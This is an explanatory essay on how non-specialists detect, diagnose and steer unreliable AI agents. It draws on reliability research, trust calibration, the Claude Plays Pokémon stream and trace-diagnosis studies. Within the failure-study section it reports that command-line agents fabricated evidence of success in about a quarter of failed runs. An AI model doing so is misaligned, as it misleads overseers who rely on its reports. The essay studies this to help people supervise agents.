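# How non-specialists diagnose and steer AI agents that are only partly competent

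## What a partially competent agent is, and what diagnosing and steering one involve

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a game controller. People now give agents work they could not do themselves, or ordinary errands without knowing how the agent operates, and then have to judge the result. Most of the difficulty appears even in a small errand, such as asking a web agent to add an adult to a hotel booking. The agent opens the right site and finds the panel for guests, but presses the "+" beside "children". *ReUseIt* (Liu, Sra and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this mistake with a web agent running OpenAI's GPT-4o.

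Detection means noticing that an agent's work is wrong. Here a glance at the guest count is enough, but the user may not look. Diagnosis means identifying where the run went wrong and why, which is harder. A user will naturally suspect that the agent misread the request, though it may have correctly identified that the number of adults had to change and failed to find the right button. Steering means changing what the agent does, by giving an instruction, editing its plan, giving feedback or taking over. The user's diagnosis determines how they steer. A user who suspects a misunderstanding will repeat the request in plainer words, which does little for an agent that cannot find the button. Telling it which row the button is in might help.

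Then the user has to check the repair. The agent may press the correct "+" on its second attempt but leave the extra child in the booking. It may also make the same mistake next week. A user can skip diagnosis by taking the mouse and pressing the button, which fixes this booking but does nothing to prevent the same mistake in the next one.

Some websites make the failure much harder to detect than others. If the site accepts one adult and one child, the failure is silent, meaning the result is wrong but there is no error message, failed test or other outward sign. If the site instead requires the child's age before continuing, that requirement makes the failure visible.

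To diagnose a fault, the user relies mainly on the trace, the record of the agent's run, which includes its plan, stated reasoning, actions, tool results and screenshots. A trace can be long, and the reasoning stated in it may not be the real cause of a click. The fault may also lie outside the model. Every model has a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and information about its surroundings (some researchers call it a scaffold). In the booking case, the harness supplies the picture of the page and turns the model's output into a click. The same wrong click can happen because the model picked the wrong button or because the harness gave it a poor picture of the page. A user who has never heard of harnesses will conclude in both cases that the AI is stupid.

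That user is one kind of non-specialist. The term covers people who lack knowledge of the task's field, of how AI agents work, or of both. Nearly everyone knows the difference between an adult and a child, so a traveller who doesn't know how agents work can still notice the booking error, but may be unable to work out its cause. A machine-learning engineer who has an agent draft a contract under foreign law knows how agents fail and could easily read the trace, but she may not see that a clause is wrong. Researchers recruit different mixtures of these groups. Some ask daily users of language models to find errors on familiar websites, while others have beginners work in a field they have never studied, so a result from one group can't be assumed to hold for the other.

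### How an agent can impress and still be unreliable

A partially competent agent does some parts of a task well and fails at others, in a pattern its user cannot easily predict. It can fail often on long tasks even if it rarely gets a single step wrong. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, the agent gets each one right 98% of the time, and the steps are independent. The chance that all 20 go right is 0.98^20, or about 67%. About one run in three would fail, even though almost every step a user watched would be correct. To complete 98% of runs correctly, the agent would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

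Real steps are not independent. An agent can do better than the formula predicts if it notices a slip and goes back to fix it, or worse if its performance declines as its record grows longer. Still, the formula fits what the evaluation non-profit METR observed in early agents. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) notes that agents often seemed to struggle with stringing actions together more than they lacked the skill for any single step. Newer models have since replaced those agents, but the multiplication applies to them too.

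Under the same assumption, an agent that succeeds at each step 98% of the time has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 34 steps and an 80% chance of finishing one of about 11. The length it can finish with a 50% chance is roughly three times the length it can finish with an 80% chance, whatever the per-step success rate.

METR measures something close to this. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a fitted curve predicts that an agent will succeed with a given probability. The horizon describes the difficulty of the task, and the agent may finish much faster. According to the update log of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The model's 50% horizon is therefore best read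 as at least 16 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam reads an 80% horizon of about 4 hours off METR's chart. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore shortens the horizon by a factor of four or more.

The exact factor is uncertain. In a post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) explains that most reasonable variations on its method lower the recent 50% estimates and often raise the 80% ones, which would narrow the gap. It is also unclear how well human time measures a task's difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI barely rises between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Within that range, then, the time a job would take the user is a poor guide to the risk that the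 agent will fail.

An average success rate also doesn't show which tasks an agent fails, or how consistently. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025 with a 50% horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again makes sense for a task in the mixed third but wastes time on a task it always fails. The user can't tell from a single failed run which kind of task they have.

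Agents' performance in actual workplaces looks even more uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models. An outsider would have trouble guessing that order, because monitoring a run and launching one sound like similar jobs. On research tasks of two to four hours, the estimated success rate was 46% in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The people supervising these agents are AI researchers, not non-specialists. Even so, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looked finished could contain mistakes that needed substantial human correction.

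Naam takes such company data as proof that the benchmark charts mislead. He estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, far short of 4 hours. He had adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The comparison is rough because it mixes different models and different ways of estimating task length, and METR has acknowledged much of the gap. Its tasks are self-contained, a program can score them, and the human times come from skilled people new to the problem, who are slower than someone who knows the project. Still, agents do seem to manage shorter tasks in company work than on the benchmark, and that matters more to a user than the exact size of the gap. An agent's benchmark record is least informative about how it will handle messy work that can't be scored automatically.

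METR has begun to test this kind of work directly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents a new round of its measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, and models remained weaker at work that called for judgment than at coding. When METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff, who are experts in that field, considered none of them useful. Recognizing a useless evaluation takes knowledge of the subject, while a failed test can show anybody that code is broken.

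### Why researchers measure reliability separately

Because averages hide this much, evaluators need to measure other things as well. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) splits reliability into four dimensions, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures kill people. Consistency is whether the agent does the same thing when given the same task again. Robustness is whether it still works when a request is rephrased, a tool breaks or a data format changes. Predictability is whether you can predict its failures from its stated confidence. Safety, defined narrowly, is how often it breaks a rule and how much harm results.

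Their measure of consistency can distinguish between agents that have the same success rate. For each task they take p, the share of repeated runs that succeed, and compute (2p − 1)², then average the results over all tasks. Two agents could each succeed in half of all runs and still score differently. If one always completes the same half of its tasks and always fails the rest, p is 1 or 0 on every task and it scores 1. If the other has an even chance of success on every task, p is 0.5 throughout and it scores 0. People who use the first agent can learn over time which tasks to keep for themselves, but with the second, a past success on a task doesn't help them predict whether the agent will succeed at it again.

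They also cannot learn much from their own corrections. If a run fails and the next one succeeds after the user rewrites the instruction, the rewrite may not be the reason, since an agent that succeeds half the time had an even chance of succeeding on the second run anyway. And if a paraphrase alone can change the result, success after a rewrite does not show that the user found the cause of the failure.

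Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times each on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose a good deal, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the assistant tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to attempt the same problem. Recent models' average confidence was closer to their average success rate. On the assistant tasks, though, their confidence scores did not get noticeably better at distinguishing successes from failures, and those of a few of the newest models got worse. A non-specialist needs scores that make this distinction in order to know which results to check. If an agent reports 80% confidence on each of 100 jobs and completes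 80 of them, its confidence is accurate on average but doesn't show which 20 jobs failed.

Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and they accept that another harness could produce a quite different profile. They also consider the objection that enough capability would make a separate measure redundant, since an agent that never fails is perfectly consistent. But no agent in their tests was close to that, and for agents that sometimes fail, the two measures can differ as much as they do in the coin-flip example.

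They argue that how reliable an agent needs to be depends on who can catch its mistakes before they do harm. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest "may be a useful assistant yet an unacceptable autonomous system", because an assistant's user reviews the output before it takes effect. That review is a real safeguard when a programmer reads the agent's code, but a user who cannot read code and approves it because the program opened without an error is in effect using an autonomous system.

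### Trust, reliance and calibration

Whether a reviewer catches anything depends partly on what they expect to find. Trust is a person's belief about how far they can depend on a system. Reliance is what the person does with its output: accept it, check it, change it or reject it. The two can diverge. A user with little trust in an agent may accept its work because the deadline is in ten minutes. Overreliance means accepting output that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting output that is right, or redoing work that needed no redoing. Calibration is the match between a person's trust or reliance and how often the system is right. (Engineers use the same word for the match between a system's own confidence and its success rate, the property that improved in the tests above.)

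Calibration is easy to measure badly. For example, an AI might give 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and two users, Ruth and Daniel, might each accept 80 of them.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 76 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Daniel | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |

Ruth and Daniel both accept 80% of the output of a system that is right 80% of the time. If a researcher asked how often the AI is right, both might answer "about 80%", and their trust would look well calibrated. Yet 5% of what Ruth accepts is wrong, against 20% of what Daniel accepts. Daniel would have had the same 20% if he had accepted everything, so his checking did not lower that share, and it led him to reject 16 good answers. A study that records only trust ratings or overall acceptance rates cannot tell the two apart. It has to count acceptances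 of right and wrong answers separately. Daniel cannot easily see the problem either, unless he gets ground-truth feedback, meaning that a source other than the AI tells him whether an answer was correct.

Much of this thinking predates language models and comes from research on people who supervise machines. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about operators in automated process plants, with examples from the flight deck. She observed that engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to monitor whether it is doing the job properly. She cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour, and said that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Human-factors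 researchers came to call this lapse complacency. They use automation bias for the related tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for other evidence, or even against that evidence. Bainbridge treated diagnosis as a skill that grows only through use and feedback, so she doubted whether an unskilled person could do the monitoring at all. One of her remedies was that "automatic systems should fail obviously" rather than silently. She also worried that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later generations of operators would not have. Someone who gives an agent a kind of work they have never done also lacks those skills. But they can often stop the run and read the trace, whereas her operators might have had only seconds to react, and Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they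 weren't rushed.

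## What spectators made of Claude's attempts to finish Pokémon Red

People who watched Claude play Pokémon Red had time, which Bainbridge's operators often lacked. In February 2025 David Hershey, who works at the AI company Anthropic, began streaming on the video site Twitch as Claude, the company's language model, tried to finish the 1996 Nintendo game. The player explores a small world of towns and caves, trains a team of creatures to fight, wins badges from eight gym leaders and then faces a last series of battles. The stream showed Claude's stated reasoning beside the game, so anyone could read much of the trace as the agent produced it. Viewers who knew the game had little trouble detecting problems, since they knew where Claude should be going, but they argued about the diagnosis.

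The first model on the stream, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, won three badges, and Claude Opus 4 won no more than that. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 won all eight but got stuck in Victory Road, the cave before the final battles. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026, according to the fullest account, *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026). An anonymous viewer wrote most of that account, and his friend Julian Bradshaw edited it. The run took 325 hours, according to Bradshaw's running notes, *Gemini 2.5 Pro just beat Pokémon Blue*.

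This evidence comes from what spectators chose to post, with no sampling and no controls. Dexerto's *What is Claude Plays Pokemon?* reported 2,000 people watching at one moment early on, but only a few viewers posted explanations. Many of them posted on LessWrong, a forum whose members follow AI closely, so they probably knew more about language models than the typical viewer did.

### What Claude received and what it could record

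Hershey released a simple version of his harness. It captures a screenshot, reads the state of the game from the console's memory and sends both to Claude, according to the description quoted in *I replicated the vision-only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased on the Fable 5*. On the early stream, Claude then wrote a paragraph or more of reasoning and chose a tool to press buttons, walk to a spot on the visible screen, or edit its notes. An overlay marked the squares it could walk on. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* explains that Claude received nothing between screenshots, so it did not see the character move or hear it bump into a wall.

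The notes mattered because the record of play soon grew too long for the model to take in at once. When the record passed a set length, Claude wrote a summary, the harness cleared the rest, and Claude continued from the summary and the notes. Anything Claude had not written down was lost, and an error it had written down could mislead it for days. In the early runs, a second copy of Claude, the critic, reviewed the notes and tried to stop the first from getting stuck in loops.

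Claude also knew a good deal about the game from its training data. A commenter on LessWrong reported that Hershey had found this knowledge often did more harm than good, and had instructed the model to rely on its notes instead.

By the time Opus 4.7 played, Hershey had removed the critic and much of the general advice. He had added tools for zooming in on part of the screen and for storing screenshots, and he let the model send longer sequences of button presses. The winning run therefore differed from the first ones in both model and harness.

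### Mt. Moon and the fainting strategy

On one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent 78 hours in Mt. Moon, a cave with a few levels on the way to Cerulean City. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (Bradshaw, 2025) describes the model going in loops, trying to talk to trainers it had already beaten, and inching along solid walls in search of exits. At about 250 actions an hour, the pace Bradshaw estimated for the next run, 78 hours would be nearly 20,000 actions.

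He blamed poor memory and poor "executive function", the psychologist's term for setting goals, ranking them and keeping to them. One commenter thought poor vision was the main problem, and another was reminded of the film *Memento*, whose hero forgets everything he hasn't written down. A regular viewer who posts as MrCheeze thought Claude's temperament was part of the problem. Claude never got impatient, so it would record that it had "THOROUGHLY confirmed NO passages" through the eastern wall and then try the wall again the next time it appeared.

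If Claude had merely forgotten that the wall was solid, writing it down should have fixed the problem, but it didn't. Impatience is one remaining explanation, but Claude may also have ignored the note, or failed to recognise the wall on the screen as the one in its notes, which would be a fault of vision. To find out, someone would have to restart the game from the same saved position many times, sometimes with the note and sometimes with the wall clearly marked as closed, and count how often Claude went back to it. Viewers couldn't run that test, and they lacked the answer key that researchers can supply when they ask people to explain failed runs under controlled conditions.

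The next run produced the stream's most discussed episode. Claude lost a battle inside Mt. Moon, and the game returned it to the last Pokémon Center it had visited, on the near side of the mountain. Claude concluded that it was on the far side, recorded the cave as cleared, and deleted its notes on the route. Whenever it wandered back into the cave, it let its whole team faint on purpose so the game would send it out again, then searched for a road to Cerulean that did not exist. It did this at least eight times in a row.

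Observers interpreted this behaviour in incompatible ways. Engadget's reporter listed the fainting among Claude's more novel solutions. Some people called it misalignment, as if the agent had turned on its own team. A commenter under Bradshaw's post replied that it was ordinary hill-climbing, in which a search settles on something that seems to work and never leaves it. MrCheeze traced the error to the fact that the road to Cerulean, Route 4, lies on both sides of the mountain, so the stretches before and after the cave have the same name.

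MrCheeze's explanation accounts for the most behavior, since it predicts the deleted notes and the search outside the cave as well as the fainting. The notes also support it, because they listed Mt. Moon as finished. Someone who saw only the battles could easily have thought the agent was clever or sinister, but to someone who had also read the notes, fainting would look like a fairly sensible plan based on a false premise.

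He was less successful at prediction. He put the chance that Claude would break out of the delusion at "basically zero", though he allowed that it might find the exit by accident. Claude got out after about 68 or 69 hours. Another commenter credited the critic, which had pointed out the loop, although the same critic had earlier endorsed the false belief.

The improvement from 78 hours to 69 is very weak evidence about the new memory system Hershey installed between the two runs. As Bradshaw notes in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* (2025), the time Claude needed for Mt. Moon varied greatly depending on how it happened to wander, and a rigorous test would require at least ten full playthroughs.

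### The search around Cerulean City

The run that had taken 78 hours to cross Mt. Moon ended around Cerulean, after 35,000 actions. To go further, Claude had to talk to a character called Bill. Instead it walked in circles, entered the same buildings and complained that the game might be broken. Bradshaw thought this happened because Claude was unwilling to try any new action. MrCheeze pointed to Claude's notes, which by then consisted almost entirely of falsehoods about its progress and where to go next. Claude followed them and examined the city's southern wall over and over.

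Claude had trouble with the same city again later. GamesRadar+'s *An AI's mission to teach itself Pokemon Red is going as well* describes it spending dozens of hours trying to leave for the south, finally getting through the right house, and then jumping off a ledge, which trapped it in the city again. The journalist blamed atrocious reasoning, which may be right but is too general to show anyone where to start fixing the problem.

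If bad notes were the main fault, wiping them should have helped. Hershey came close to trying this when he abandoned the run and restarted the game with a different memory system. Claude then wrote a different falsehood in its new notes, the claim that it had cleared Mt. Moon. So the bad notes probably came from the model's habits more than from an accident in one file, and wiping them would have helped only temporarily. One restart is weak evidence for this, especially since the harness had also changed.

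### The tables taken for an elevator

Late in 2025, Opus 4.5 spent hours looking for an elevator in the Team Rocket Hideout, an underground maze. It once announced that it had found the elevator's brown doors, but it was looking at a pair of tables. Elsewhere in the maze it mistook a grey wall for the elevator. Poor vision is the obvious explanation, and it is partly right, because the real entrance looks more like a rug than a door.

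Close observers noticed that Claude's errors clustered when it was near its goal, which poor vision alone does not explain. It tried to step onto green boxes as if they were the floor arrows that move the player around, though much of the rest of the time it could tell them apart. At a gym, it walked straight past a tree it needed to cut down while reasoning about finding an open path. It identified the tree minutes later, after giving up on the path. The model and the tree were the same both times, so the difference must lie in what Claude was doing at the time.

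*A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* calls this a propensity to see what the model thinks might exist. Viewers also watch most closely when the goal is near, which could make errors at those moments seem more common than they are. A simple way to test whether the search causes the error is to show the model the same screenshot in a fresh conversation that never mentions an elevator. If it still reports an elevator, the fault is in its vision. If it reports two tables, the search produced the mistake, and sharper images wouldn't necessarily fix it.

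### What later models and richer harnesses revealed

Specialists mostly agreed that Claude's first problem was vision. Futurism's *Gotta Botch It All* quotes Hershey on how poorly Claude understood the screen, and NYU Tandon's *AI models compete in classic Pokémon game challenge* quotes the games researcher Julian Togelius, who also began with the problem of what the pixels mean. Bradshaw had put executive function first in March 2025, but by April, after watching Google's Gemini as well, he thought vision might be the primary obstacle.

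The puzzles in Victory Road require the player to push boulders onto floor switches. According to *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon*, neither Opus 4.5 nor 4.6 could see the switches. Opus 4.7 could, and it finished the game. But a viewer objected in the comments that 4.6 had often noticed the switch. Its stated reasoning mentioned a distinct-looking tile and then dismissed it as an item or decoration. Claude had once written a note on what a switch looked like, which helped with later puzzles until it deleted the note in a clean-up. The viewer concluded that the apparent vision problem was mostly a reasoning problem, and partly one of visual memory.

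The trace is useful here because it can show whether the tile is missing from the stated reasoning or is mentioned and dismissed, which are different failures that lead to identical play. The stated reasoning might not be the real cause, but 4.7's run fits the objection fairly well. In one puzzle, 4.7 had the switch's position in both its notes and its stored screenshots, but still took nearly a day to work out that it should keep pushing the boulder left. Hershey presumably added the zoom tool with these switches in mind, but it made no difference there because 4.7 could see them without it.

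The runs of Opus 4 and Opus 4.7 came closer to testing the impatience theory. Opus 4 kept better track of how long it had been stuck, and Hershey told viewers that its output showed distress about this, but it still won only three badges. Opus 4.7 was quicker to change tactics, which helped inside puzzles but also led it to abandon dungeons that it could have solved. It left one dark tunnel to get a move that lights up caves, though the harness was already marking the walkable squares. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up* (2026) disagrees with MrCheeze and credits persistence. Opus 4.5 spent weeks, and some 50,000 steps, in an office building because it kept ignoring a key on the floor. It eventually picked the key up on one trip, whereas a more impatient agent might have left for good before then.

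Viewers had routinely declared that run doomed and asked Hershey to step in. Their forecasts could also be too optimistic. A commenter who followed the question on the prediction site Metaculus recalled that the 2025 forecasts had clearly overestimated Claude's speed, partly because he kept posting his own impressions of its progress. Bradshaw had described how Claude could seem close to success, with careful reasoning behind every action, though often from faulty premises. The 2026 forecasts did much better.

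Gemini's run suggests that a harness can help a model a great deal. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, a nearly identical game, in May 2025, about a year before Claude finished Red. Joel Z, the software engineer who developed the harness, gave the model text labels for objects on the screen and a text map that filled in as it explored, and he kept changing the harness during the run. The first win took about 106,500 actions, and a second, with a newer version of the model and a more developed harness, took 36,801.

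Labels and a map in text let Gemini get by without reading pixels, but the map also made up for poor memory and poor planning, because it recorded where Gemini had been and its blank areas showed where to go next. Gemini's success therefore doesn't establish that Claude's trouble was vision. After winning, Gemini kept playing and got lost in Mt. Moon. Bradshaw suspected that the map was now a handicap, because it had no unexplored areas left to draw the model onward.

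A more informative change to the harness came in April 2025, when Gemini was stuck in a maze in the Rocket Hideout. Joel Z added a separate copy of Gemini that only planned routes and was told to work through a standard search algorithm by reasoning alone. The agent then solved the maze. Gemini could evidently find the route when it was told how to search and had no other task, which supports the executive-function diagnosis.

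Newer models have needed less of this help. Gemini has since finished Blue with a harness roughly comparable to Claude's, though it could still write its own scripts for finding routes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 finished the remake, Pokémon FireRed, in just over 50 hours from screen images alone. Anthropic released only short, edited videos of that run, and Bradshaw notes some reason to suspect that earlier playthroughs were in the training data. Even clean wins would be weak evidence about which of the old diagnoses was right, because a new model tends to improve in vision, memory and planning together. *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal* describes a race between two models in one harness, so the harness at least can't explain the difference in their results.

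### Reading the agent as a stuck person

Nearly all the lay explanations treat Claude as a person who is half blind, amnesiac, stubborn or deluded. Bradshaw said it played worse than a six-year-old. Sam Marks replied that at eight or nine he couldn't leave the game's first room because he didn't know to stand on the carpet and press down. Another commenter added that games feel intuitive to people only because designers test them on people until players stop getting stuck. Bradshaw's benchmark of 26 hours for an average human to finish the game also drew criticism, since it comes from a website where players who finished submit their times. He answered that people do get stuck, but they try new things and learn from their mistakes.

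Comparing Claude to a human player can mislead spectators about the causes of its failures as well as about its skill. A person notices walking into a wall, and one who has read every walkthrough does not usually spend days failing to find Bill. Some of the faults were in the harness. Joshua Levine posted an extract from Hershey's list of harness changes for Opus 4.5, which shows that the walking tool could accidentally steer the character onto spinning floor tiles. Hershey described this as impossible for the model to realize. The harness had also taken the next screenshot without waiting for the character to stop moving.

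Still, the analogy helped people find real faults. Marks himself suggested separating memory, vision and executive function, and he guessed that visual memory was the weakest. Hershey later gave Opus 4.7 its store of screenshots. In Cerulean City the model mistook the Pokémon Center for the shop because of its blue roof, then found the actual shop and corrected itself by referring to a stored image. The effect on the run was probably small, but a diagnosis borrowed from human psychology had identified a part that somebody could usefully repair. The label "amnesia" was useful in much the same way, since it led people to inspect the notes. "Stubborn" was less useful because, as Opus 4.7's detours showed, giving up sooner could help or hurt.

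Bradshaw's friend estimated in 2025 that Claude would have got about ten times further through the game if a person had given it a little guidance once an hour. Viewers had no way to try this. Joel Z could give Gemini instructions, and when it was stuck in the Rocket Hideout he told it directly to stay on its current floor and solve the maze, but it left the floor anyway.

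## Studies that ask people why a failed run failed

Several research groups have studied diagnosis more directly than the Pokémon stream allowed. They give people the trace of a run, tell them it failed, and ask for the cause. Participants therefore don't have to notice the failure themselves, as they would if an agent failed silently at work. Finding the cause is still hard, even for people who build agents.

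### The gap between the first error and the first symptom

The first mistake in a run and the first sign of trouble can be many steps apart. Suppose the owner of a shop asks an agent to enter her March sales on a tax form. The trace might go like this:

1. The agent finds two spreadsheets, "sales" and "sales_new", and opens the second, assuming that it covers March. It covers April.
2. It deletes duplicate rows.
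3. It adds up the sales column.
4. It saves the result in a file called "March total".
5. It enters the total on the form.
6. The form rejects the entry, because it doesn't match the March card payments that her bank reported.
7. The agent adds up the column again, gets the same total and tries entering it without the comma.

Nothing looks wrong until step 6. Someone who works backwards from the rejection will first suspect the form or the arithmetic, as the agent does in step 7, but both are fine. To find the cause, they have to ask where the total came from and then look at the dates in the spreadsheet. The owner might recognise April's sales at a glance, but a programmer who had never seen her accounts might not, even if he is good at reading traces.

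Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, measured this gap in agents that work through the command line. They collected 1,794 runs, of which 1,184 had failed, from seven models in three harnesses on 89 tasks with automatic tests. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and their pass rates of 19% to 45% are now out of date. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted an analysis of each run, and two people checked it against the trace. For every failed run they marked three steps: the decisive error that determined the failure, the point of lock-in after which the agent never got back on course, and the first observable sign of failure. In the shop owner's trace these might be steps 1, 4 and 6.

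Half of the failed runs had made their decisive error by step 7, and half had locked in by about step 12. When a sign of failure appeared, the median was about step 16, and a typical failed run lasted 27 steps. Within a single run, the median gap between error and lock-in was one step, and 39% of runs had no gap, so there was usually less time for a rescue than the five steps between the two medians suggest.

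Zhao and colleagues conclude that failures often stay hidden until recovery is no longer possible. However, annotators label a run as locked in with hindsight, when they see that the agent did not recover, so a person might still have rescued it. The shop owner, for example, could fix everything at step 6 by pointing to the other file.

The word "hidden" needs qualifying too, because about 72% of the failed runs contained some observable error signal, almost the same share as the successful ones (74%). The agents responded to at least one signal 92% of the time in successful runs, but in failed runs they did so before lock-in only 37% of the time. A person reading along would often have had an error signal to act on, but she couldn't have treated it as proof that the run was failing, because successful runs contained such signals about as often.

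The causes of failure also help explain why traces are hard to read. In 57.9% of failed runs, the decisive error was that the agent ignored, forgot or misread information it needed and already had. Zhao and colleagues call these errors epistemic. The largest group of these, 30.7% of all failures, began with a false premise. In one run, the agent learned that sudo, a program that grants administrator rights, wasn't installed. It concluded that it lacked permission to create a folder and built everything in the wrong place. Agents lacked the necessary knowledge or skill in 32.8% of failures, and something in their environment blocked them in 9.4%. Epistemic errors were the largest category for every pairing of model and harness.

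A false premise is easy to miss because the steps after it follow sensibly from it, as Claude's fainting strategy followed from the belief that it had already crossed Mt. Moon. The later parts of a trace can also distract the reader from the cause. After lock-in, the agent mainly tried to repair the wrong problem in 24% of failed runs, typically for another 21 steps, and fabricated evidence of success in 26%. A reader who finds a mistake has not necessarily found the cause, since 71% of the successful runs also contained at least one error, from which the agent recovered.

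Some of these failures are easier to recognise if you know what the user wanted. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the opening part of a run and judge whether the run had already locked in. It identified 18.2% of such cases when given only the task's name and 28.8% when also given the requirements. Where the agent had neglected a stated requirement, the figure rose from 3% to 22%. This was a test of a model, but it suggests that the person who set the task has an advantage over a technically skilled stranger.

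The gap also appears outside command-line tasks. *AgentTether* (2026) analyses failed runs on simulated banking tasks by a newer model, Qwen3.7-max, using the benchmark's own list of required actions instead of annotators' judgment. The cause came before the symptom in 62 of 78 runs, by a median of four required steps.

Specialists can trace a failure to its source, but slowly. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three annotators each spent 23 to 31 hours trying to work out which agent and which step had caused each failure in runs by teams of agents. They were still unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. If an agent had failed to find something on the web, they had to visit the sites themselves to see whether it was there.

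### Explanations for people who can't read a trace

Few non-specialists will spend 30 hours on traces, so they need someone or something to explain the failure. Joshi (2026), in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, tested how much explanations help. The participants were ten software developers with up to five years' experience and ten people who worked in product management, design and annotation. Each looked at three failed runs of a coding agent, one in each of three formats, in random order.

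In the first format, participants got the raw trace. In the second, they got the trace and asked a chatbot of their choice why the agent had failed and how to fix it. The third was a report from Joshi's system, with a diagram of the run, a written explanation of the cause and recommended fixes.

| | Raw trace | Trace and chatbot | Structured report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root cause accuracy, non-technical | 18% | 52% | 76% |
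| Root cause accuracy, technical | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Minutes to understand, non-technical | 12.8 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Minutes to understand, technical | 8.4 | 5.2 | 3.0 |
| Confidence (1–7), non-technical | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| Confidence (1–7), technical | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.1 |

Non-technical participants with the structured report did better than developers who had the trace and a chatbot. But the chatbot alone, which anyone can use by pasting in a trace, had already raised the non-technical participants from 18% to 52%, a larger gain than they made going from the chatbot to the report.

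The exact numbers deserve little weight. Joshi is the only author, and each of the ten people in a group saw one failure per format. If Joshi had marked answers right or wrong, every accuracy figure would be a multiple of 10%. Figures such as 18% and 52% imply some kind of partial credit, but the paper doesn't give the marking scheme or explain who decided what the right answers were. If the right answers came from the same classification of failures that the system uses to write its reports, people who read a report had nearly been given the answers.

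The failures were rather artificial. The agent ran on GPT-4, an old model, and worked on programming problems from a standard benchmark. Joshi varied how many rounds it could take, allowing only one or two in some runs, and in 18 of the 32 failures the agent ran out of rounds. Participants saw failures from different categories, so the round limit wasn't always the answer, but we can't learn much from this collection about how agents fail when they have enough rounds.

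The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the causes. Its discussion attributes 43.8% of the failures to planning, but its table lists one planning failure in 32. The larger figure equals 14 of 32, the number left after removing the 18 step-limit cases, so the discussion seems to count all the remaining failures as planning failures.

The ranking of the three formats is more credible than the size of the differences between them. The ranking is the same for both groups on every measure, and a written explanation would probably help a designer who can't read a log.

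Still, a chatbot can make a wrong diagnosis of its own. For *AgentTrace* (2026), researchers gave a language model full traces, told it at which step the system had failed, and asked for the root cause. In 47.4% of its 173 errors, it named the step where the failure appeared. In the shop owner's case, that would mean blaming the form. More recent models also disagree with one another. For *ReCast* (2026), researchers asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 to identify the root-cause step in 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed on 766 runs. On 384, no step got a majority, so people had to decide. The diagnosis a non-specialist gets may therefore depend on which chatbot she uses.

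### Looking for a bug whose cause the researchers knew

Hutter and Pradel (2026), in *AgentStepper*, used two faults whose causes they could state precisely. Their tool, also called AgentStepper, is a debugger for coding agents that shows a run as two parallel conversations, one between the agent's program and the model and one between the program and its tools. It also summarizes each event in a sentence and shows how the code changed after each action. The 12 participants were computer science students and doctoral candidates, four of whom knew nothing about agents built on language models. Half used AgentStepper, and half read the logs in an ordinary code editor.

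The participants first answered 14 questions about a run in which the agent got stuck repeating the same edit. Log readers scored 64% and AgentStepper users 67%. In both groups, people more familiar with agents generally scored higher. Everyone could program, so programming knowledge alone didn't make a trace readable. Each group had only six people, so the link with familiarity rests on twelve scores.

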